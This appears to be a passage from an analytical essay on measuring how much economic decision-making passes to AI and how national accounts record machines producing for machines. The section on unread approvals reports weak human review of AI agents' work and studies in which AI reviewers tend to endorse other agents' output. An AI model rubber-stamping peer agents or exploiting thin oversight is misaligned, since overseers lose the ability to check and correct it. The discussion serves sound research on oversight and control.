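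Public evidence therefore doesn't support even a rough percentage for investment by AI. A company could calculate a range from its own files. In a last invented case, a company invests $200 million in a year. Its AI maintenance system spends $6 million replacing worn machines without human approval. The board approves the other $194 million, including $120 million for projects that rest on AI forecasts. Analysts made independent forecasts for $90 million of those projects and passed on the AI's figures unchecked for the other $30 million. AI decided at least 3% of the company's investment, and up to 18% if the board's approval of the unchecked $30 million was a formality.

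## Combining the measures into one figure

A government that knew AI's share of decisions in trading, lending, purchasing and investment would probably want one number for the whole economy. Statisticians would calculate it as a weighted average of the shares in each field. The choice of weights can affect the result more than any of the measured shares.

### Weighting by the money that moves

The most obvious weight is the amount of money that passes through each field in a year. All the figures here are invented, and fixed investment means spending on buildings, machines and software:

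| Field | Yearly flow | AI decision share | Amount AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in existing assets | $100 trillion | 70% | $70 trillion |
| New loans | $5 trillion | 40% | $2 trillion |
| Procurement | $10 trillion | 5% | $0.5 trillion |
| Fixed investment | $5 trillion | 1% | $0.05 trillion |
| Total | $120 trillion | about 60% | $72.55 trillion |

AI decides about 60% of the total, mostly because secondary trading has five-sixths of the weight. Secondary trading only moves existing assets from one owner to another. Without it, AI decides $2.55 trillion of $20 trillion, or about 13%.

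The 60% figure would also be a poor warning sign. Suppose AI's share of fixed investment rose from 1% to 50%, so that software chose half of all new factories and data centres. The total would rise by only 2 percentage points, less than the 2.5 points it would rise if AI's share of trading went from 70% to 73%.

Trading arguably belongs in the combined figure, since share prices affect how cheaply companies can raise money. But turnover is a bad measure of that influence, because the same share can change hands many times in a day.

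### Other weights

The European Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* advises choosing weights that fit the goals of the index. Giving every field the same weight produces 29% here. As the online methodology guide *Chapter 6 Weights* points out, equal weights imply that everything in the index is equally important, so they are less neutral than they look.

Value added, meaning a firm's sales minus the cost of its inputs, is a better weight for purchasing because it avoids double counting along a supply chain. In the earlier example of a loaf of bread, the miller buys wheat for $1 and the baker buys flour for $3. If people make both purchases, AI's share is zero. If a wholesaler's software then buys the flour for $2.90 and sells it to the baker for $3, the same flour reaches the same baker but is now counted twice. Total procurement rises from $4 to $6.90,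 and AI's share rises to 42%. If statisticians weight each firm by its value added, the wholesaler counts for 10 cents of the loaf's $7, and AI's share is about 1%. That may be too low if the software chose between fifty mills, because it then directed the full $2.90.

Weighting by assets shows what AI controls at a given moment. Suppose AI manages 2% of $150 trillion in shares and bonds, approved 10% of $50 trillion in outstanding loans, and chose 0.5% of $100 trillion in buildings and equipment. It then controls about 3% of the total. AI can do 70% of the trading while managing only 2% of the securities because of market-making algorithms. Weighting by assets also double counts, since it includes both a factory and the bond that paid for it.

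Statisticians could also weight decisions by how hard they are to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. Statisticians could therefore set these weights without knowing whether a person or a system decided. If undoing a decision costs 0.1% of its value for a trade, 10% for a loan, 20% for a purchase and 60% for an investment, AI's share is about 7%.

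| Weight | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Yearly flow | 60% |
| Equal weights | 29% |
| Yearly flow without secondary trading | 13% |
| Cost of reversing the decision | 7% |
| Assets | 3% |

All five figures describe the same invented economy. For anyone worried about losing control, the cost of reversal is the most relevant weight, but it is hard to estimate and changes with market conditions. Selling a large block of shares, for example, costs little in a calm market but can be ruinous in a crash.

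### Unread approvals and new labels

Even with good weights, the combined figure will be wrong if the data on who made the decisions are wrong. Suppose tests of human review find that managers approve many purchases without reading them, and that AI decides 40% of procurement rather than 5%. The figure excluding secondary trading would then rise from 13% to 30%.

One warning sign is that approvals multiply while the number of reviewers stays the same. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case at the AI developer Anthropic, where automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week as potentially harmful and people review about 50 of them. Adding a second AI system as a reviewer may not help much. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites studies in which AI reviewers tended to endorse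 other agents' work, particularly when they shared an underlying model.

Companies may also change their labels to meet a target. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes research by Wu on regulations that rely on a specific metric, such as a crash-test dummy. Wu found that firms without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly optimised for the test and neglected the broader aim. If a regulator capped the share of lending decisions made by AI at 50%, a bank could rename its model a "scorecard" or pay someone to click "approve". The reported share would fall soon after the cap took effect, while staffing, software bills and the speed of decisions barely changed. A cluster of banks reporting 48% or 49% would be another sign of relabelling.

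### Many agents, few decision-makers

An AI decision share of 40% could come from a thousand systems that often disagree or from one model with a thousand users. None of the weights above distinguishes between these two cases.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence on capability is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because all 21 pairs of models come from the same seven.

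The similarity matters because independent errors cancel out in a crowd and shared errors do not. If each of N agents has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues found that the second term was about half of a single model's variance, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of that variance.

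In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) applied the idea to AI agents that manage people's savings. Kohli built a simulated stock market from 33 years of historical returns on 20 large American companies. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk daily and trades. The agents follow rules, but Kohli set how closely their views agree based on measurements of real language models.

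Three numbers determine how many independent investors these agents amount to:

- H, the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same AI provider, is 0.66, because one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.
- c, the part of the variation in models' views that is common to all providers, is 0.48, based on the work of Ross and colleagues.
- h, the part of the variation in agents' views that is specific to each client, is 0.4, which is Kohli's assumption.

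The average correlation between two agents' views is then:

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H] = 0.6 × [0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66] ≈ 0.49

With very many clients, the effective number of independent investors is 1 divided by this correlation, or about 2.0. It rises to 2.7 if we use the market shares of the providers that businesses use, and to only 3.5 if no provider has a significant share.

The result depends heavily on h. The formula would give about 1.5 investors if h were 0.2, and about 6 if h were 0.8. Chatbot use is also only a rough guide to which models manage people's money. But even 6 investors is very few for a system that might serve millions of clients.

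In the simulation, market-wide selling came mainly from automatic rules that cut risk when prices fell or became volatile, because many agents applied them at once. Having so few independent views mostly didn't cause market-wide crashes, because agents that prefer one company to another all buy the first and sell the second without selling the market as a whole. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had almost no effect on the worst falls. Spreading trades over five days, varying the rules between clients and capping agents' trading during market stress together reduced those falls by 63%.

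Concentration mattered much more when one provider made a mistake. The same false signal lowered the market by up to 1.05% when it affected the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. The number of independent decision-makers is therefore a useful indicator of the risk from shared errors, but a poor indicator of the risk from synchronised selling.

Kohli's results come from a simulation because data on agents' real trades don't yet exist at scale. Other evidence on how alike the models are is mixed. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports a working paper in which ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all favoured concentrated portfolios of large technology companies. But Kazinnik (2026), in a European Central Bank working paper on withdrawals from investment funds, found that language-model investors held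 differing beliefs, which weakened their coordination.

Regulators could measure the problem directly from the total of agents' trades. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell one share a day. Purchases and sales will typically differ by about 10 shares if the agents decide independently, and by 100 if they all do the same thing. A typical difference of 70 would mean they were acting like two independent investors (100² ÷ 70² ≈ 2). Kohli describes a way for companies to combine their totals without revealing any client's trades.

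### Measuring presence or decisions

Some indices avoid these difficulties by measuring the amount of AI rather than the decisions it makes. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses public data, covering much of the world, on AI investment, companies' adoption of AI, industrial robots and data centres' electricity use. The paper states that it "does not directly measure full agentic delegation", and it distinguishes companies that use AI from those that have handed decisions over to it.

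Presence can rise a lot without any decisions passing from people to AI. Data centres use more electricity when people generate more videos, and a factory robot may repeat one programmed movement for ten years. Conversely, a small credit model on an ordinary server could decide who gets a billion dollars in loans and hardly change any of Gondauri and Batiashvili's figures.

The two kinds of measure already differ within one company. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, but "leads" only 26% of its research and development work. Even when AI "leads", people still supervise the work and approve the results. The share of work that AI leads is the better warning of a loss of control, partly because it was below 1% six months earlier, while the share of code has little room left to rise.

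### Delegation without losing control

The main objection to using any measure of AI's share of decisions to measure lost control is that people delegate all the time and can change their minds. An autopilot makes nearly all the small steering adjustments on a long flight, but the pilots know where they are going and can take over. Someone who buys an index fund stops choosing stocks but can sell the fund tomorrow.

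*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have this ability at several levels, and they can lose it at a lower level without losing it higher up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep alternatives to the AI system, institutions that can change the arrangement, and the right to decide.

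This objection shows that a high share doesn't prove people have lost control, but they may still have lost it, because the ability to take over can disappear while the share stays the same. A bank whose models have decided 90% of its loans for ten years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to assess a loan. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. It recommends that teams keep a register of everything they have delegated, and that people be able to take any of it back easily and without stigma. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loss of influence that is "effectively irreversible", so statisticians should test whether people can regain control.

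### A test of reversibility

The test is whether people could resume making each kind of decision, how quickly, and at what cost. Being able to resume making decisions is different from being able to undo a single one. A bank might be unable to cancel last year's loans but have staff ready to decide on tomorrow's.

Some of the data already exist. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), financial firms keep a register of the IT services they buy from outside suppliers. For services that support critical functions, they record whether they have an exit plan, how easily they could replace the supplier, and whether bringing the service back in-house would be "easy", "difficult" or "highly complex". They also give a target, in hours, for restoring each function after a failure.

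But a bank could answer "easy" because it can run the same model on its own computers, even if nobody there could decide on a loan without it. Replacing one supplier's model with another's doesn't return any decisions to people either. The register also relies on firms' own assessments and isn't designed to cover models that a bank builds and runs itself. It would be much more useful if firms also had to report whether staff could make these decisions without a model, and when they last checked.

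The best way to check whether people could take decisions back from an AI system is to switch it off for a while. In a hypothetical trial, a lender turns off its models for a week in a region that receives 1,000 applications, and staff manage to decide 400. Recruiting and training enough people to handle the rest would take nine months. Using staff would cost an extra $50 per application, or $2.6 million a year. If the region earns $2 million a year in profit, people could take the decisions back, but the lender would then lose money there. Competition can therefore make delegation irreversible in practice even when every manager has the authority to end it.

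A change that one firm can reverse also may not be reversible for all firms at once. One lender could hire experienced loan officers from its rivals, but if every lender tried this at once, there might not be enough of them. One investor can leave an index fund in a day at little cost, but if everyone left together, prices would collapse. Regulators would therefore need to estimate the time and cost of reversing the change across a whole industry, and could not rely on an average of the firms' answers.

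### A small set of figures

Statisticians should publish four figures for each field and not combine them:

- the AI decision share by value, with a range for uncertain cases
- the share of planted errors that human reviewers catch
- the effective number of independent decision-makers
- the time and cost for people to take the decisions back

For lending in the invented economy, the results might be that AI allocates 40% of the money (range 30% to 55%), reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, and the models act like three independent lenders. People would need nine months and an extra $50 per application to take over from AI.

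Separate figures are harder to manipulate than a single index. A bank that pays someone to click "approve" can lower its reported AI share, but that person will miss the planted errors. Each problem also needs a different remedy, such as better review, more varied models or more trained staff. In a single index, an improvement in one measure could hide a decline in another. Pistillo and colleagues similarly say that no single measure is reliable for AI companies, and they propose seven, including the computing power that agents can allocate to experiments without asking anyone.

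The argument for a single index is that people notice one number and ignore a long list. The UN (2026) faced this problem when its expert group on alternatives to GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in May. In November, the UN reported that views were still divided between no headline number, a few, and a single index. Four figures are few enough to remember. If a government insisted on one, AI's share of fixed investment would be the best choice because investment decisions shape what the economy can produce for years and are hard to undo, but this share also has the weakest data.

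## How GDP counts machines producing for machines

Measuring how much AI decides would not show who benefits. Economists look for that in the national accounts, where much depends on the rule that machines never count as consumers, however much they use.

### Who can consume

The System of National Accounts (SNA) divides economic activity into production, consumption and the accumulation of assets. The UN Statistics Division's draft chapter on economic units describes consumption as satisfying "human wants or needs". Households consume for themselves, while governments and some non-profits consume on behalf of the population. Companies produce and accumulate assets but do not consume, except for central banks, whose services count as benefiting the whole community.

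All of these units are either people living in households or organisations that law or society recognises. An AI system is neither, so statisticians treat it as an asset and whatever it uses as its owner's spending. Electricity for a family's fridge is final consumption, but electricity for a company's data centre is intermediate consumption, which GDP leaves out. The chips that electricity powers are capital formation, which GDP includes. Another draft chapter, the UN Statistics Division's *Use of income accounts*, applies the same logic to food, treating a company's purchases as either inputs to production or payment in kind to its employees.

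This rule would apply even to an AI system that effectively owned itself. Statisticians would treat it as an ordinary company and record its undistributed profits as saving. They would count anything it bought for its own purposes as an input or an investment.

The accounts can make people look better supplied than they are, because they count some spending that mainly serves machines as human consumption. If a family pays $200 a month for an AI agent that mostly exchanges messages with other agents, the whole $200 is household consumption. The rule for government spending is even looser. The draft treats public administration and security as services that everyone consumes automatically, "without any action on their part". A government could spend its entire police budget on guarding data centres, and all of it would count as consumption on behalf of the population.

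### AI as software, data as an asset

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 version but changes how statisticians record AI and data. The UN Statistics Division's *Digitalisation*, a draft of the new chapter on these subjects, classifies AI as a special type of software. It encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item, a separate line showing how much of their software is AI.

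That line will leave out robots with built-in AI and the chips in data centres, which will still count as equipment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that AI investment still has no standard definition as an asset category and is closely related to equipment, software and research. Many countries may also lack the line for years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is helping them move to the new standard by 2029–30, according to NorvanReports' *How New Data Standards Will Transform Our Understanding of the Global Economy*.

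Whether AI software counts as investment also depends on the length of the contract. A licence that lasts more than a year is an asset, while a six-month subscription to the same program is a service that the customer uses up. Suppose a company pays $10,000 either way. With the subscription, the supplier's value added rises by $10,000 and the customer's falls by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change until the customer sells something made with the software. With the licence, GDP rises by $10,000 immediately. A shift to longer contracts could raise GDP even if the software did nothing different.

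Under the new rules, data count as an asset if a company will use them in production for more than a year. Most companies produce their own data and never sell them, so statisticians value the data by adding up what it cost to plan, collect and store them. When a person lets a website record their behaviour, the website's spending on the recording may count as investment, but the person counts as producing nothing.

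The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has tested this change on American data. In BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On*, experimental estimates show that including companies' own data raises average growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. The effect is small, but the change enlarges the part of GDP that can grow without anyone consuming anything. If a company's machines record data for its other machines to use over several years, the cost of recording that data now adds to GDP.

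### Two automated firms

Two hypothetical firms with no staff could trade only with each other and add nothing to GDP. If, for example, one sells the other $50 of route planning in a year and buys $50 of computing in return, and each uses up what it buys within that year, their sales total $100 and so do their costs, which leaves zero value added.

The result would be the same if each firm sold $50 billion of services. Raising prices wouldn't increase total value added either. If one firm charged $60 and the other still charged $50, the first would have value added of $10 and the second minus $10.

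This result follows because the production and spending methods must give the same GDP, an identity included in slides by van de Ven (2022), the SNA's lead editor. The two firms' services involve no final consumption, investment or foreign trade, so both methods give zero. Machines therefore can't raise GDP just by selling each other more services that they use up.

Two firms can add to GDP by building durable machines for each other. Suppose each sells the other a $50 machine made with its own ore, energy and robots. Sales total $100 and there are no purchased inputs to subtract, so GDP rises by $100. The $100 appears as investment on the spending side of the accounts and as company profit on the income side. No person has received a wage or a product, and the firms' human shareholders, if they have any, can't expect a dividend from two companies that only swap machines.

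Some of this growth only replaces worn-out equipment. If $80 of the firms' equipment wears out during the year, net domestic product, which is GDP minus this wear, rises by only $20. The draft SNA also subtracts the depletion of natural resources, so if the firms used up $15 of ore, the net figure would rise by only $5. The UN Statistics Division considers net figures conceptually better than gross ones and strongly encourages countries to compile them, although wear and depletion are hard to measure.

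Net product is a good check on whether the firms produce more than they use up, but it can't show whether people benefit. If the firms' equipment lasted for decades and only $5 of it wore out in the year, net product would rise by $95 before subtracting depletion, even though people would still receive nothing.

### Ten years of growth with falling consumption

The same rules allow a whole economy to grow while people consume less. In this invented example, prices and population stay the same, exports equal imports, and each kind of spending changes at a steady rate:

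| Year | Household consumption | Government consumption | Investment | GDP | Household consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 | 70% |
| 1 | 69.3 | 15 | 18.5 | 102.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 66.4 | 15 | 42.8 | 124.2 | 53% |
| 10 | 63 | 15 | 122 | 200 | 31.5% |

In this example, GDP doubles from 100 to 200 in ten years, an average of about 7.2% a year, while household consumption falls by a tenth, from 70 to 63. GDP still grows because investment rises by 107, far more than the fall of 7 in consumption. The example doesn't show whether investment could keep growing while households bought less.

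The early years would not look alarming. In the first year, GDP grows by 2.8% and household consumption falls by 1%, which could be mistaken for a mild squeeze on families during an investment boom. By the tenth year, GDP is growing by almost 13%.

In a second economy, every kind of spending doubles, so household consumption rises to 140, and government spending and investment each rise to 30. GDP is again 200 and average growth 7.2%, but people consume more than twice as much as in the first economy. Human exclusion would therefore show up in the components of GDP but not in the headline figure.

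An analyst needs the level of household consumption as well as its share of GDP. If household consumption had risen to 80 and investment to 105, GDP would still have reached 200 and the household share would still have fallen, to 40%. But people would have been consuming more than at the start, so on this evidence their disempowerment would be relative, not absolute.

Household spending also leaves out services that governments supply to individuals, such as schooling and health care. The SNA adds these services to household spending to get actual final consumption, which the UN Statistics Division calls a better indicator of living standards. If 9 of the government's 15 pays for such services throughout the ten years, actual consumption falls from 79 to 72, and its share of GDP falls from 79% to 36%. If the government also taxed the automated firms and spent another 7 on health care, actual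 consumption would not fall, but household spending still would.

### What the figures miss

Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics reveal an economic transformation only after long delays. Statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services companies buy, and existing surveys usually combine these services with other software. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. A firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same in those results as one that runs its warehouses with AI.

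When two automated firms sell each other services, their trade leaves GDP unchanged, but it belongs in the supply and use tables, which record how much of each product every industry makes and uses. If AI services had their own row in these tables, statisticians could see sales between automated industries growing even while GDP stood still.

Even complete tables would not show how work had changed. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with steam power. If such tables had existed during the industrial revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines used in production and more cotton produced, but seeing the factory system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, higher spending on AI agents would indicate that companies were using more of them, but not what the agents did or which decisions they had taken over.

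The accounts can also understate how well off people are. If a chatbot accurately sorts medical cases or helps with a legal problem that once required a paid professional, recorded output may fall even though people get the same help. According to Coyle and Poquiz, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid plan in May 2025. The accounts don't explicitly record the free users' benefit as household consumption. The UN Statistics Division says the accounts don't understate the supplier's total output, because the prices of its other products cover the cost of the free ones. But the accounts can still misstate how much of that output goes to households.

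The fall from 70 to 63 in the invented economy could therefore be harmless if people had stopped paying for advice they now got free, but not if they were buying less food. Anyone investigating a falling household share should start with what people have stopped buying.

### Training a model

The cost of training an AI model counts as investment or intermediate consumption depending on how long the developer expects to use the model. Suppose a developer with no customers yet spends $60 million on domestic electricity and $40 million on staff to train a model. If it expects to use the model for several years, the model is an asset, statisticians value it at cost, and GDP rises by $100 million. If it expects to replace the model after eight months, the model isn't an asset, because assets must be used for more than a year. The $100 million is then intermediate consumption and adds nothing to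 GDP until customers pay for something made with the model. Developers replace their models often, so statisticians' assumptions about how long models last could noticeably change measured growth.

AI systems could run the experiments and produce the data to train their successors, using electricity and chips from other automated firms. Because models are valued at cost, each generation that lasted more than a year would add its cost to GDP, even if it was no better than the previous one and no person ever used it. The same thing happens with physical machines in the machine-swapping example.

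Cheap improvements have the opposite problem. In a later draft, the UN Statistics Division tells statisticians not to record investment when an AI program learns from experience, because the cost is likely to be small. They may instead assume that the program will last longer. A model that became much more capable this way could take over a lot of work without any rise in recorded investment.

Statisticians usually record training data separately from AI models because a company may be able to reuse the data. If a database is useful only for training one model, they may include its cost in the model's value. When the data and the model both last more than a year, this choice affects how much of a country's investment appears as AI, but not GDP. Coyle and Poquiz point out that valuing training data by what they are worth, rather than what they cost, would be circular, because their value depends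 on the value of the AI services they make possible.

### Homes and services from companies

The SNA assumes that companies do not give consumption goods to households. This assumption is reasonable while companies mostly sell to people or employ them, but it could mislead if automated companies supported people directly.

A company with no staff might spend $10 million a year on free meals for the town around its data centre, to keep local people on its side. Statisticians would probably treat the meals as a business cost, like the company's electricity. If the diners were employees, the meals would be part of their pay and would count as household consumption. If the government taxed the company $10 million and provided the meals itself, they would count in households' actual consumption. People eat the same food in all three cases, but the accounts record them as receiving it in only the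 last two. In an economy where company provision replaced wages, the household consumption share could exaggerate human exclusion.

GDP counts building a new home as investment and only the rent as consumption, so investment can include production for people. If 20 of the 122 invested in the tenth year of the invented economy went on homes for people to rent from companies, that part of the boom would be for people. Analysts should separate homes from data centres and factories before concluding that machines are producing mainly for other machines.

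### Exports to automated economies

GDP includes exports no matter who buys them. If a country's data centres sell $50 billion of computing to automated companies abroad, its GDP rises by $50 billion, even though the buyers use up the computing as an input. The buyers' value added falls by $50 billion unless they sell something made with it. One country can therefore report strong growth from machine-to-machine trade that would cancel out in world GDP. If the two countries sold each other equal amounts of computing and used it all up, neither country's GDP would rise, as with the two firms.

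People in the exporting country might still benefit. If the export income reaches households and they spend it on imported food and clothes, their consumption rises. If the data centres' owners spend it on more imported chips, investment and imports rise instead, and households don't benefit.

Ireland has already had a year of GDP growth that bore little relation to its people's lives. In 2015, multinational companies moved valuable intellectual property there, and official GDP growth was 26%. *2025 SNA / BPM7* (Tebrake, 2026) quotes an Irish economist who called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Household consumption grew far more slowly, so here too the components of GDP gave a better picture of people's lives than the total.

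Trade statistics record the product and the country it went to, but not whether a person eventually benefited. Finding that out requires tables that follow inputs across borders and through several industries. The OECD already produces tables of this kind, and Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to expand and harmonise such work. (A proposed measure called AI GDP avoids national borders by treating the AI sector as if it were a separate country.)

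Computing is also harder to locate than most exports. The UN Statistics Division notes that cloud companies can shift work between servers, and even between sites, which makes it hard to know where production happened. If a company moved its computing overnight from one country's data centres to another's, some GDP could move with it, although nobody in either country would consume more or less.

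## Whether growth can continue while human consumption shrinks

In the ten-year example, rising investment doubled GDP while household consumption fell by a tenth. The accounting rules allow this, but a common objection is that it couldn't happen in practice, because companies that lost their human customers would have no reason to invest. GDP would then fall along with consumption, and everyone would notice.

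### Ghost GDP

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional market memo dated June 2028. In the story, companies start replacing office workers with AI in early 2026. They spend the resulting profits on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The displaced workers take worse jobs and spend less. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Yet for part of that time, nominal GDP grows at mid-to-high single-digit annual rates. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* calls this "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

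Economists objected that no such output can exist. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If labour's share falls from 56% to 46%, the difference goes to the owners of capital. They spend some of it and save the rest, which finances investment. GDP cannot rise while every kind of spending falls. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, makes the same argument.

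This is a good objection to ghost GDP as the memo defines it, but it doesn't rule out human exclusion. As evidence that demand would hold up, Albrecht cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that the biggest cloud companies are spending on data centres. That spending would keep GDP growing even if households bought less every year. Someone must receive the resulting income, but they could spend it on things other than human consumption.

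Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AI's owners can't earn billions unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot, and asks, "Otherwise, where do you think all the AI revenue is coming from?" The argument works if the revenue ultimately comes from people, but two automated firms could also earn revenue by selling each other machines.

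The memo could still be right that AI would cause a slump. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* objects that the memo has no explicit economic model, which makes its assumptions hard to see. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* identifies an important assumption, that AI destroys jobs and profit margins while the AI industry buys nothing from the rest of the economy. But data centres need concrete, electricity and builders, and Citadel Securities reports that their construction was already increasing hiring in early 2026.

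Citadel Securities lists five conditions for a lasting fall in demand:

- companies adopt AI much faster
- AI replaces nearly all labour
- governments do not respond with spending or tax changes
- investment absorbs very little of the extra saving
- computing can expand without limit

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms that lose from it have so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. He finds no evidence of this. The memo describes such a scenario, in which laid-off professionals default on their mortgages and software companies default on their loans, but these defaults are hypothetical.

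Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a milder precedent, the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British GDP per person rose but wages stagnated. An economy can therefore grow for a long time while workers gain little. But British industry still needed workers, so the pause can't show whether growth would continue without them.

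### How weak demand could shrink the economy

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas provides the kind of model the memo lacks. It begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Machines take over both jobs, and the workers' wages fall to zero. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day. Its machines could produce 10,000, so nobody has a reason to build more.

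Imas then adds numbers. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Workers get 60% of all income, so the average is 62 cents (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62). People also do some baseline spending, 38 in this example, whatever their income. Firms produce only what people buy, so output is:

38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts labour's share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Average spending from each dollar of income falls to 23.5 cents. Baseline spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls by 48%, to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

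The result depends on people not wanting much more when prices fall. If baseline spending had doubled to 77, output would have stayed at about 100 even with a labour share of 5%. It also depends on nobody investing the money that owners save. Imas drops that assumption in a second version, where savings can finance investment but interest rates can't fall below a floor. Investment would then have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to absorb the owners' savings. Imas thinks firms wouldn't find that many profitable projects, and in this version output falls to about 37.

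In the first version, if baseline spending is 40, output starts to shrink once labour's share drops below about 57%. That seems too pessimistic, because the American economy has grown a great deal since 2000 even though the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share has fallen by about 11 percentage points. Investment and new kinds of consumption have evidently offset much of the effect, although a fall over 25 years gives people more time to adjust than a sudden one.

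Imas thinks AI probably won't make growth negative, because that would require several unlikely things at once. Labour's share of income would have to fall very far, wealthy people would have to stop wanting new things, and governments would have to do nothing. Imas still expects weak demand to slow growth, and suggests a public investment fund that pays everyone dividends from shares they can't sell.

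If Imas's collapse happened, GDP would fall by about half, which would clearly register the exclusion. The exclusion could be hidden in GDP only if investment took up more than half of output, which Imas considers unrealistic. In the ten-year example, investment reached 61%. The disagreement is therefore about whether firms can profitably invest that much when households aren't buying.

### An economy that reinvests everything

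In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that can keep growing while human consumption shrinks. Producers reinvest everything they make except what workers need to live on, which von Neumann treated as a production cost, like fuel. If robots replace the workers, even that consumption disappears.

Here is an invented example with two goods. At the start of the year there are 80 tonnes of steel and 100 robots, which never wear out:

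- 80 robots mine ore and make 1.1 tonnes of steel each, 88 tonnes in total.
- The other 20 robots use up the original 80 tonnes of steel to build 10 new robots.

The year ends with 110 robots and 88 tonnes of steel, each up 10%. Next year, 88 robots make steel and 22 build robots, and both stocks grow by another 10%. At this rate, they double about every seven years without any sales to people.

The investment is also profitable. Suppose a robot costs 11 tonnes of steel. A steelmaking robot earns 1.1 tonnes a year, or 10% of its price. Two robots that build other robots start the year with 8 tonnes of steel, so the robots and steel are together worth 30 tonnes. By the end of the year there are three robots, worth 33 tonnes, which is also a 10% return. The return on wealth equals the growth rate, as it does in von Neumann's model generally.

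A robot is worth building here because other firms will pay for what it makes, so investment doesn't need human customers. But firms must expect each other to keep expanding. If steelmakers thought the robot builders were about to stop buying, they would cut production, and the economy could end up in a slump like the one Imas describes. Von Neumann also assumed unlimited natural resources, whereas in a real economy growth could stop when good ore or cheap energy ran short.

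An economy that starts with human workers also has to finance the machines needed to reach this state. Some of the saving that pays for machines today comes from wages, which automation may reduce. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) use "artificial labour" to mean AI and robots that do people's work. They define "breakaway" as the point when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour are enough to finance further automation.

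Edhan and Hellman show that a shift of income towards owners who save can strengthen breakaway even when automation lowers output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing to automate costs 24 a year. Capital and artificial labour earn 50, and their owners save 40% of it, or 20. Workers also earn 50, and their savings have to supply the remaining 4. More automation then raises the income of capital and artificial labour to 60 and cuts wages to 36. The owners now save 24 and no longer need the workers' savings, although total income has fallen from 100 to 96.

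Falling wages can also shrink the economy. Imas describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the economy's capital. As old software competes with new programmers, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Continued growth is therefore more plausible if most saving comes from companies and wealthy owners rather than from wages.

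### Positive wages and a vanishing labour share

People might keep working and earning throughout. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. An employer would then pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If people and AI share all types of work, output in the long run is:

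A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit. Total wages are A × H, so labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). For example, let A be 1 and H be 100:

| Computing (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

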